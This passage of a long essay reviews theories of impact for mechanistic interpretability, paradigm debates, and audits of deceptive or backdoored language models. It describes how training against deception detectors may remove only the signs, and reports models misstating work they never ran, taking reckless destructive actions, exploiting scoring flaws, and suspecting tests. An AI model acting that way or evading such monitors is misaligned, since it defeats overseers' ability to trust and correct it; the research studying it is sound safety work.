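The two theories about prediction also require general principles about how mechanisms change as models grow. Nanda illustrates these theories with the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Induction heads form abruptly during training, which suggests that other abilities might also arrive suddenly. To forecast such a jump, researchers would need principles that hold for systems nobody has built yet.

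Auditing a finished model would give its developers what Nanda calls a mulligan, or a second try. They would search the model's internals for signs of misalignment, release it only if they were confident that it was safe, and otherwise train another. As with a search for dangerous capabilities, finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was nearly complete. Auditing for deception is less demanding, and Nanda thought developers might manage it by looking at random parts of a model. He regarded it as a theory of impact in case interpretability proves harder than he hoped.

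A rough calculation shows what the lower bar allows. Suppose deception involves 20 of a model's components, scattered at random, and auditors can understand 5 percent of all components. The chance that they recognise at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so the search is well worth doing. But if they initially thought deception was 50 percent likely and then found nothing, they should still put its probability at about 26 percent, which is too high to justify releasing a powerful model. The calculation also assumes that deceptive components are no harder to understand than the rest, which may be false if the model has learned to hide them.

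Training AIs to interpret other AIs addresses the amount of labour that interpretability takes. If people can build aligned systems near human level, those systems could use interpretability tools on more powerful ones. People would need to understand little about the powerful model themselves, but they would have to trust the AI interpreting it, and the tools would have to work on a system more capable than the one using them.

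Most of the theories about shaping training need tools that stay reliable under optimisation pressure. The clearest case is to put a tool into the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Developers could add a detector's score to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + β s(h)

Here s(h) is the detector's score for how deceptive the activations h look, and β sets the weight of that score. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters to lower L. The score falls if the model stops deceiving, but also if it keeps deceiving with activations that the detector misses. Researchers call the second outcome Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. In Nanda's ambitious version of the theory, the tool is so good that training cannot Goodhart it. In the modest version, evasion is possible but difficult, so training tends to produce honest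 models anyway.

Three other theories apply similar pressure less directly. Better human feedback would let the people who grade a model reward it for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Informed oversight would let people do this in recursive schemes, where they use each generation of AI to help train the next and need to check every step. Eliciting latent knowledge concerns models that have information their overseers lack. Such a model could learn to report that information, or only what a human observer would believe. Nanda credits Tao Lin with the idea of penalising behaviour that takes a long explanation, in the hope that simulating a human requires extra mechanisms that make the explanation longer. The idea fails if some dishonest ways of reporting also have short explanations.

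Developers could intervene on training by inspecting a model early, before it is capable enough to hide anything, and abandoning the run if it looks misaligned. This can put less optimization pressure on the misalignment detector than training against it would. Abandoning seven runs out of eight only selects one of eight candidates, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network at every step. A fallible detector might therefore stay reliable when used to choose between runs but not when used as a training signal. This approach still depends on misalignment being visible early.

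Interpretability could also provide evidence about threat models, and a single good example could be enough. Theorists have proposed that a network might learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it to pursue, which they call inner misalignment. Researchers would look for a case of this in a real model and show it to sceptics, to persuade more people to work on the problem. If alignment turns out to be very hard, finding a model that seems aligned but is deceptive might also persuade developers to slow down. Researchers would only need to explain the one case, but their explanation would have to withstand hostile scrutiny. This only works if the threat already exists in a recognisable form in models researchers can study, and if the sceptics respond to evidence. If researchers find nothing, they will have learned little about later systems.

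The lowest-rated theory, coordination between rivals, requires far more. Two companies that each fear the other will release something dangerous inspect each other's models, see that they are safe, and feel less need to hurry. This works only if the companies give each other access to their models, the inspected model is the one in use, and the method withstands a developer who has a motive to fool it. Regulation needs nearly the same reliability, because regulators would base legal requirements on the audits. Norm setting requires only that interpreting a system before release become easy enough for people to expect it.

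The two theories about culture require the least progress in interpretability of any in this group. The first is that researchers who understand their models better will also understand how they fail. Nanda illustrates the second with Olah's analogy of a bridge. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing a proper structural analysis, they would notice when it was missing. A thorough account of one small network could similarly make researchers notice what they lack for larger models, even if the largest remained opaque. Neither theory guarantees lower risk, since researchers who understand their models better may also build more capable ones sooner.

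Microscope AI would avoid deploying agents. Developers train a system on a hard task, such as predicting which compounds will make good drugs, then work out how it does the task and apply the knowledge themselves. This requires a deep understanding of the parts of the network that encode knowledge people don't already have. The theory also assumes that people can use this knowledge and can compete with those who simply deploy the system.

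### Auditing or training

Auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated theories. Nanda was much keener on it than others in the group. He doubted that an interpretability tool could be used in training without the pressure breaking it, whereas the others thought it could.

Nanda reasoned that a model receives no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so its deception might be easy to detect by inspecting its internals, even if its outputs never reveal it. He wrote that if he knew sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools couldn't detect. One reader replied that a very capable model inspected by humans may be more like an adult whose mind is being read by a group of five-year-olds.

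Nanda reports the opposing intuition that a mind which expects a scan could acquire harmless habits of thought that happen to lead to harmful actions, so a scanner would find no deceptive thoughts at the time. It would then be better to use the tools earlier. Sophisticated deception presumably develops from clumsy deception, so penalising the clumsy kind during training may prevent the sophisticated kind from developing. It is also unclear what an audit achieves. If the model is safe, the audit changes little. If the model is dangerous and its developer withholds it, a less careful rival may release something similar. In that case, the audit helps only if it persuades other people or makes rivals less inclined to race.

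Leaving the rivals aside, the two camps want the same result and could even use the same detector. Their apparent dispute over what interpretability is for is largely an empirical disagreement about how often training against a detector removes the deception and how often it removes only the signs. If it usually removes the deception, developers who keep the detector out of training are wasting it. If it usually removes only the signs, developers who train against the detector gain nothing and lose their independent check on the finished model.

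The question was still open four years later. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay from early 2026, Nanda defended work that some safety researchers called "the most forbidden technique". Some of the criticism targeted Goodfire, an interpretability company that proposes to use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, no longer treated auditing as the obvious choice. He did not know whether training against one probe (a small classifier that reads activations) would spoil other kinds of tool, whether researchers could train a fresh probe on the finished model, or how much harder a probe is to defeat when training receives no gradients through it, all of which experiments could test.

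Nanda also guessed more precisely when a tool would survive being used in training. Gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so if a model can do well on a task only by defeating the tool, the tool has to be very robust. If the model could do equally well in an acceptable way, the tool only has to make the unacceptable way less convenient. Nanda and his co-workers found that removing the directions for unwanted concepts while fine-tuning a model worked to some extent.

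Experiments would not settle everything, because people who agree on every fact about gradient descent could still disagree about how companies will behave and how much risk is acceptable. A critic who replied to the essay expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it teaches models to conceal things. On this view, the burden of proof wrongly falls on those who suspect harm, so safety researchers should hesitate to develop the technique even while its effects are unknown.

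### The entry that declines to give a theory

In his fourteenth entry, "epistemic learned helplessness," Nanda asks, "Idk man, do we even need a theory of impact?" He adds that he can hardly imagine a world where understanding our black-box systems is not helpful. The entry's name refers to the habit of distrusting persuasive arguments after learning that one cannot reliably tell good ones from bad.

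This position deserves to be taken seriously because each of the other theories is a chain of uncertain steps, and a clever person can construct such a chain for almost any research. Someone who picks projects by the most convincing chain may mostly be rewarding skill in argument. If understanding is useful across a wide range of futures, researchers could reasonably pursue it without predicting which one will happen. The discussion group preferred this entry to four actual theories of impact, including microscope AI and regulation.

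This entry has two weaknesses. Helpful work can still be less helpful than something else the same people could have done, and that comparison is difficult without a theory of impact. The entry also gives no standard for when an explanation is good enough, although the standard varies a lot among the other entries. Still, someone who accepts this entry can do interpretability, guided by curiosity and by what the methods make possible. If many researchers work this way, the methods and the object of study hold the agenda together, rather than a theory of impact.

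### Two later lists

Nanda's list inspired the exercise in *Impact stories for model internals*, which its organiser ran as a workshop session in July and August 2023, with eleven theories. The exercise still included auditing, oversight, latent knowledge, scientific understanding and microscope AI, but left out coordination between rivals, norm setting and regulation. It also still included communicating the risks of AI, with the warning that progress in interpretability could also create a false sense of security.

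Several of the additions need hardly any human understanding. In mechanistic anomaly detection, for instance, developers record how a model normally arrives at its answers and flag any answer it reached differently, without having to understand either process. The organiser chose "model internals" instead of "interpretability" because "interpretability" implies that a person interprets something.

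The topic had attracted all the workshop's participants, but they shared no single theory of impact. Three people who gave feedback before the workshop each had a different favourite (scientific understanding, editing models and auditing). In the session, the most popular choices were auditing, anomaly detection, latent knowledge, scientific understanding and unlearning (removing some knowledge or ability from a model). This diversity surprised the organiser.

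In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a shorter list with four main theories of impact:

- **Science of misalignment.** When a model does something harmful, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, researchers find out whether it was scheming or confused.
- **Help for other areas of safety.** Researchers compare a model before and after a safety technique, for example, to see what the technique actually changed.
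- **Preventing egregious actions.** Cheap probes watch a possibly misaligned model while it works, and closer investigation follows when one raises an alarm.
- **Direct help with alignment.** Developers use internals to influence what a model learns.

The team chose these theories partly to suit interpretability's strengths. It considers the field good at qualitative insight but weak at completeness and precision, so it selected theories that do not require high-confidence explanations and set aside attempts to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned. It proposes gathering evidence about one incident instead of conducting a full audit. The team admits that this is an easier problem, and that solving it would leave open what to do about a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving its developers.

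The force-multiplier and auditing-for-deception theories appear in this list almost unchanged. Evidence about threat models is now called the science of misalignment, and the team notes that rigorous evidence would be valuable even to people who want AI progress to slow down. Shaping training remains, with a caveat close to Nanda's original worry that enough pressure from gradient descent breaks every such method. The team is most hopeful about nudging a model from one solution towards another. In preventative steering, for example, developers add an unwanted concept to the activations during training and remove it afterwards, so that there is less pressure on the model to learn the concept itself.

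Even the fourteenth entry has a later version. The team supports making interpretability useful on today's models without a clear theory of how the work would make advanced AI safer, provided that people outside the field actually use the result. It calls this a diversifying bet. Requiring real users sets a standard of success, which Nanda's version lacked.

The team's theories do not include coordination between rivals, norm setting, regulation, microscope AI or forecasting jumps in capability. Their absence from one team's list does not show that these routes are no longer viable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote with many others, still includes prediction and microscope AI among the field's applications. Microscope AI does look less relevant as a way to avoid deploying agents. According to Help Net Security's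 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a calculation about black holes that physicists had found too laborious to finish. The physicists got their answer by running the model, without first having to extract its methods.

### What developers have used

Checking trained models is the route with the most evidence of use. In April 2026 Anthropic applied several tools to Claude Mythos Preview, including a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few learned components. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, gives examples of components that seemed to stand for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts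 from the later stages of training and used components for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means). Such monitoring is the first half of intervening on training, and the second is changing or stopping the run.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that produces explanations in ordinary language. The researchers start with two copies of the model being studied. They train one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scores better if the reconstruction is closer to the original. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In a test where AI agents had to investigate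 a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave the tool to an AI investigator, which looked for places where a model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the results of its tests, describes a case in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that one strategy had won decisively in its runs, though it could not run code. A careful reader could have spotted the false claim without interpretability, but only the descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the claim was not an honest mistake.

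Such findings partly realise three theories: auditing, auditing for deception and training AIs to interpret other AIs. But the investigator worked mainly on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, rather than searching for hidden faults in a model that seemed fine. Anthropic also judged that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment, so they gave it no reason to withhold the model. Auditing is meant to inform such decisions, but Anthropic would probably have made the same one without the tool.

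Other routes have had smaller successes. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This is evidence of a different threat from inner misalignment, since the model was serving the user's aims. Policy analysts have also started to use such findings. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The institute concludes that governance should rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards. Nanda had imagined regulators making audits a condition of release, but here interpretability has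 influenced the argument about regulation by casting doubt on testing.

In his early 2026 essay, Nanda called the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental and "non-load-bearing". The practice has since grown, and by November Anthropic was using interpretability tools to help score audit transcripts systematically. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how the internal states it found changed the model's behaviour. Nobody has shown that a release depended on interpretability, which Help Net Security reports was one of several sources of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing.

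### One method and many purposes

All nineteen entries, including the one that gives no theory, depend on the assumption that people can learn something from a network's internals that they could not learn as well from its outputs. This is a hypothesis about networks and the available tools. Beyond it, the theories have little in common except the aim of avoiding a catastrophe. They involve different users and decisions, and some uses can tolerate much more error than others. A description that is right seven times out of ten could give a researcher good ideas, but it would be useless to a company deciding whether to trust its rival.

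Having nineteen theories therefore protects an agenda from failure less than it seems to. The theories differ in how they use an understanding of models, but they all require researchers to get that understanding first. However many theories researchers add, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed the chance that this first step does.

No single theory passes the removal test either. Both later lists omitted coordination between rivals, and interpretability research continued. When the DeepMind team judged that complete explanations were out of reach, it kept using its existing skills and selected theories that needed only partial explanations, so the method's limits determined which purposes were worth keeping. Interpretability has also gained a purpose that Nanda did not list. In the discussion of his 2026 essay, he wrote that researchers had not yet shown model internals to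 be useful for anything important except probes that detect misuse. These probes are classifiers that monitor a deployed model for signs that someone is using it to cause harm, and they require almost no understanding of how the model works.

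## What hypotheses and methods do interpretability researchers share?

Shared ideas about networks might hold interpretability together if no theory of impact does. Many researchers doubt that the field has enough shared ideas and call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet settled on common concepts, methods and standards. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the field has had a paradigm from the start. It inherited this paradigm from computational neuroscience, which studies how brains process information, and from connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units.

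### An inheritance from the study of brains

Interpretability researchers inherited from connectionists the assumption that neural networks represent things. Connectionists also held that a representation can be distributed across many neurons, that several representations can overlap in the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

Sharkey finds the methods just as familiar from neuroscience. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what individual neurons do by finding what makes them fire. Interpretability researchers similarly search datasets for the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists also burn, cool or stimulate parts of a brain to see what changes, much as interpretability researchers delete or alter activations. The two fields have similar standards for a worthwhile result, too. For example, a 2005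 paper reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and a 2021 paper reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

The idea that representations can overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition, needs an example. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must keep track of three features: whether the text is in French, whether a bracket is open, and whether the text records a chess game. The network can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

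French = (1, 0)
bracket = (−0.5, 0.87)
chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

For a French text without brackets or chess, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative values detects only French. If a bracket is also open, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer detects both features at half strength. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them occur at once.

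### Two waves and their anomalies

Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", small paradigms within the inherited one. When the first wave began around 2012, some machine learning researchers doubted that deep networks contained any structure people could understand, so finding and documenting such structure was a contribution in itself. By 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues were describing features as the fundamental units of networks, joined by weights into circuits.

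Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were the anomaly that ended this wave. In the example above, the first neuron's activation rises with French and falls with both open brackets and chess, so no single label fits it. If researchers can't tell what individual neurons represent, they will also struggle to explain circuits made of them. Neuroscientists had known of similar neurons in brains since perhaps 1998, and Sharkey finds it curious that interpretability researchers hadn't borrowed this idea along with the others.

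The second wave began in 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. The components that a sparse autoencoder learns are directions φ, which it adds up with strengths α to approximate the activations h:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Only a few of the strengths are above zero for any one input. In the example, the autoencoder should recover the three feature directions from the activations of two neurons. This method, too, came from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a version of it in 1996.

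The superposition hypothesis may still be wrong about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. So neither the existence of polysemantic neurons nor the success of sparse autoencoders proves the hypothesis. They also treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation, since researchers have found representations that do not fit it.

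Sharkey lists several problems that the second wave has not solved. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature, although features are supposed to be the basic unit. Some features seem to need more than one dimension. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Nobody has a general way to tell where such a feature ends. The theory also doesn't explain why features lie at particular angles to one another.

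Other problems come from the autoencoders themselves. A small autoencoder misses features, but a larger one may split a feature such as French into French recipes and French contracts. A specific component can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a component for words beginning with S may not activate on one such word because that word has its own component. Researchers have only piecemeal fixes for representations that span several layers or several attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). Sharkey also lists mixed results on practical tasks, and thinks one disappointing set in 2025 tipped the field into crisis.

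### From features to mechanisms

Sharkey tentatively suggests that a third wave could draw on parameter decomposition, an approach he and his colleagues are developing. It splits up a model's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders split up its activations. Goodfire explains that reading activations does not immediately reveal the computations that produced them. The basic unit of parameter decomposition is a mechanism, a part of the weights that does one job. A feature is whatever property of the input activates a mechanism.

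In practice, researchers write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple terms:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

When the matrix multiplies activations x, each term adds a vector in the direction U, proportional to the component of x along V, so a term adds nothing if x has no component along V.

Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so researchers need further requirements to choose among them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) looks for simple terms, as few of which as possible matter for any one input. It also requires that the terms that don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Without this last requirement, one could invent a separate term for each text in the training data that gives the right output for that text alone. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about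 how the network works. The requirement rules this out because the terms for other texts would change the output if some of them were left in. To enforce it, training includes an adversarial search for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

In June 2025 Sharkey admitted that existing versions were not scalable or robust enough to show that the approach resolves the anomalies in practice. Ten months later, Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 terms in use, of which about 205 mattered for the average token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many terms available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, which replace part of a layer with a wider and sparser substitute, used more components whenever more were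 available. The contrast is good evidence that the new method avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

The evidence that the terms capture the network's real mechanisms is more mixed. When the researchers kept only the terms that their method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well after 20 steps of the adversary's search, but after 160 steps the output bore little relation to the original model's. The team also edited one term by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, even though the team had chosen a task that suited its method.

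Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, developed a version that needs less compute because it decomposes only the weights involved in chosen inputs and leaves the rest in a catch-all part. In a somewhat larger model, they looked for the terms that let the model complete two common lines of Python code, which abbreviate the library numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd". When they swapped the directions in which a numpy term and a pandas term write, the model gave each library the other's abbreviation, and its behaviour on other text hardly changed. Swapping is a stricter test of whether the terms are real mechanisms than removing them, because the method does not train for swaps, though memorised abbreviations are an easy case.

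The online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, expecting that the approach will have to scale up by several orders of magnitude for the most capable models and that there will be no known right answer to check the results against.

One reader of the announcement objected that the method relies on most mechanisms being inactive most of the time, while a deceptive model might use the mechanisms behind its deception on much of the text it produces. Someone replying for the team pointed out that the method had already found a mechanism in use on nearly every token, and that it should work poorly only when many mechanisms in the same layer are active almost all the time. Nobody knows yet whether deception involves that many constantly active mechanisms in one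 layer.

### Disputes over the diagnosis

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's essay, doubted that parameter decomposition differs much from earlier methods. He rewrote a passage of the essay to describe "Activation Decomposition", and the argument read almost as well. He also argued that researchers already intervene on activations to check that a feature affects the output, and so implicitly treat features as parts of mechanisms. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave, and that it naturally resembles the methods whose anomalies it is meant to solve. The later result on feature splitting suggests that the change of unit makes a practical difference, but does not settle how deep the change is.

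Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected to the claim that the field already has a paradigm. He asked what people should then call a field without a "remotely satisfactory" one for the parts that really matter. Sharkey had already written that researchers do not have to like a paradigm to have one. Benson-Tilsen is judging the field's concepts and methods by whether they serve a purpose, so the two could agree on every fact about them and still disagree.

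One commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who had a background in neuroscience, questioned whether interpretability inherited its ideas from that field. The commenter argued that most of the ideas on Sharkey's list date from a period when neuroscience, psychology and AI were closely mixed, so they don't belong to neuroscience alone. The commenter added that some of the methods are too general to trace to one field, since scientists of nearly every kind remove or boost something to see what happens. Another commenter complained that Sharkey had left out research on explainable AI, which had already discussed many of the same problems.

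Sharkey concedes that the choice of parent field is subjective. Interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning, because it has had to fight there for recognition and for an agreed set of facts and practices. This weakens the rival explanation, because if the same people with the same beliefs have a paradigm under one parent field but not another, the inherited ideas alone cannot determine where interpretability begins and ends.

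### The senses of "mechanistic"

Community may explain the boundary better. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which people use the word "mechanistic":

- In the narrow technical sense, it describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, it describes any research on a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it describes whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
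- In the broad cultural sense, it describes all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while studying image classifiers, to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's answer. The distinction was useful in that field. But when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, others had already spent years probing activations, analysing neurons and testing them with interventions. These earlier researchers had held their own workshop since 2018, and by 2021 it was one of the most popular in their discipline.

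Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers differed mainly in culture. Many came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Until 2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at private workshops. Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

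The boundary between the older and newer interpretability communities had little to do with technique, as the treatment of activation patching shows. In this method, researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from another input and observe how the output changes. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but excluded the paper he credited with the method. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. Many researchers from the older community later adopted the label anyway, partly because the newer community had attracted money, students and attention.

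### What counts as an explanation?

Researchers who disagree about features and mechanisms might still agree on what a good explanation of a network would be. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to state such a standard. They define the field as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false.

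They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a network multiplies small numbers by looking up a memorised table. The explanation that it adds repeatedly would predict every answer correctly but describe the wrong process, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network handles numbers outside the table.

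This standard rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They consider it a precondition for the field's success. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the approach similarly has at its core a belief that trained networks have a mechanistic description people can understand.

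The field's practice often falls short of the standard. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers for the assumptions that would justify their causal claims. For example, if removing a component damages a behaviour, concluding that the component produces the behaviour requires assuming that the removal did not disrupt something else. None of the ten papers had a section stating such assumptions, and a second audit of 30 papers found the same. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, so it is unclear what they represent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that researchers often call features "semantically meaningful" without any formal criterion.

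Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation, given by its actual computations. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on a finding by Méloux and colleagues that more than one explanation of a behaviour can meet the field's own criteria. Both claims can be true, since the available tests may fail to identify the computation a network actually performs. Agreement on a standard would then be less useful than it sounds, because two teams could both meet it and still describe different mechanisms.

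### Boundaries and changes

The removal test suggests that few individual hypotheses are essential to interpretability. Research continued after the discovery that single neurons often do not represent single features. It would probably continue without the linear representation hypothesis too, since known exceptions have not stopped it. Bushnaq and colleagues no longer treat features as fundamental, but they are clearly still doing interpretability. This fits Laudan's idea of a research tradition better than Lakatos's idea of a programme with a fixed hard core. Explanatory optimism is harder to give up, at least for researchers who hope to reverse engineer a network, though those who train probes to detect misuse can do without it.

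The replaceable hypotheses guide daily research much better than explanatory optimism does. Researchers could infer from the superposition hypothesis that they should look for directions and prefer solutions in which few are active. Bushnaq and colleagues take the quantities they optimise directly from the requirements for a mechanism. Explanatory optimism, which the field would find hardest to give up, offers no such guidance because it is equally compatible with studying neurons, directions or weights.

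Shared hypotheses explain the field's changes better than shared purpose does. Polysemantic neurons can explain why researchers moved from studying neurons to studying directions, but the hope of preventing a catastrophe cannot, because it was much the same before and after the move. The crisis of 2025 is less clear. Poor results on practical tasks may mean that sparse autoencoders find the wrong features, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to understand networks. But these results especially troubled people whose purpose required the tool to be useful.

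Shared hypotheses explain the field's boundaries less well. Computational neuroscientists share most of the inherited ideas, yet Sharkey is surprised by how few of them study large language models. The older community of language researchers shared the newcomers' methods and object of study, but for years the newcomers did not treat it as part of their field. Concern about existential risk explains this separation better, because it drew many of the newcomers to the field. But it does not explain why they chose to study internals when others with the same concern chose evaluations or governance, and it no longer separated the two groups once researchers with other motives adopted the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if alignment researchers turn away from interpretability, many people and some of the money will leave, but others will continue out of curiosity and a belief that people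 should understand the tools they use.

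## Does an agenda fall if its theories of impact are refuted?

Alignment researchers had heard a detailed case for turning away from interpretability well before the disappointments of 2025. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) answered Nanda's list entry by entry and rejected most of it. Charbel-Raphaël taught interpretability himself and regretted having steered so many students into it. In June 2023, fourteen of the sixteen research projects at the end of Arena, a training programme for safety researchers, were about interpretability.

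His general case has four premises: other methods would serve each purpose better; one line of work cannot optimise for many objectives at once; a complete list of a model's features would not reveal whether the model is dangerous; and success could speed up AI capabilities, leaving less time to make powerful systems safe. Technical progress alone cannot refute these premises, because all four could hold even if researchers learned to identify every feature in a network.

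### Other means to the same ends

Charbel-Raphaël thought that whatever someone wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do it better without. On norms for AI companies, he cited a paper with fifty statements about what they should do, none of which mentions interpretability. He recommended governance work for coordination. He also disputed Nanda's example of prediction. Researchers discovered the sudden jump by testing models' behaviour during training, and interpretability only showed that it coincided with the appearance of induction heads.

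A direct test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), mostly supports him. It gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58 percent with its best tool. That tool had a second AI write many varied texts for the model to continue, and it worked without access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders hardly helped. On one group of models that were easy to audit, tools that use internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but this gain did not carry over to harder models. The result partly reflects the investigator, which sometimes had good evidence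 but failed to form the right hypothesis.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, did better three months later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that secretly exploited known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Agents given the descriptions found this root cause without seeing any training data. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders again did not help. But when agents could search the pretraining data, which included documents about the flaws, searching worked so well that the descriptions added nothing.

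The descriptions seem most useful for beliefs that a model doesn't state. On 10 of 16 tests, they suggested in more than 5 percent of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion. Asking the model afterwards relies on it answering honestly.

The same tool did much worse on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcript.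 The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that the feature caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens.

So the premise is a good rule of thumb with an important exception. Interpretability has done best where a model's outputs are uninformative and the training data is unavailable or nobody would know what to search for in it. Auditing for deception is meant for such cases. Charbel-Raphaël later conceded that calling it "out of reach" was a little too strong, though he still thought auditing without interpretability was much simpler.

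His answer to the top-rated theory, that interpretability would speed up other alignment research, is weaker. He accepted it only on condition that the other theories succeed, and he thought almost all of them fail. But interpretability helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find faulty training data, and their discovery did not depend on regulation, coordination between rivals, or a full audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

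### Objectives, features and capabilities

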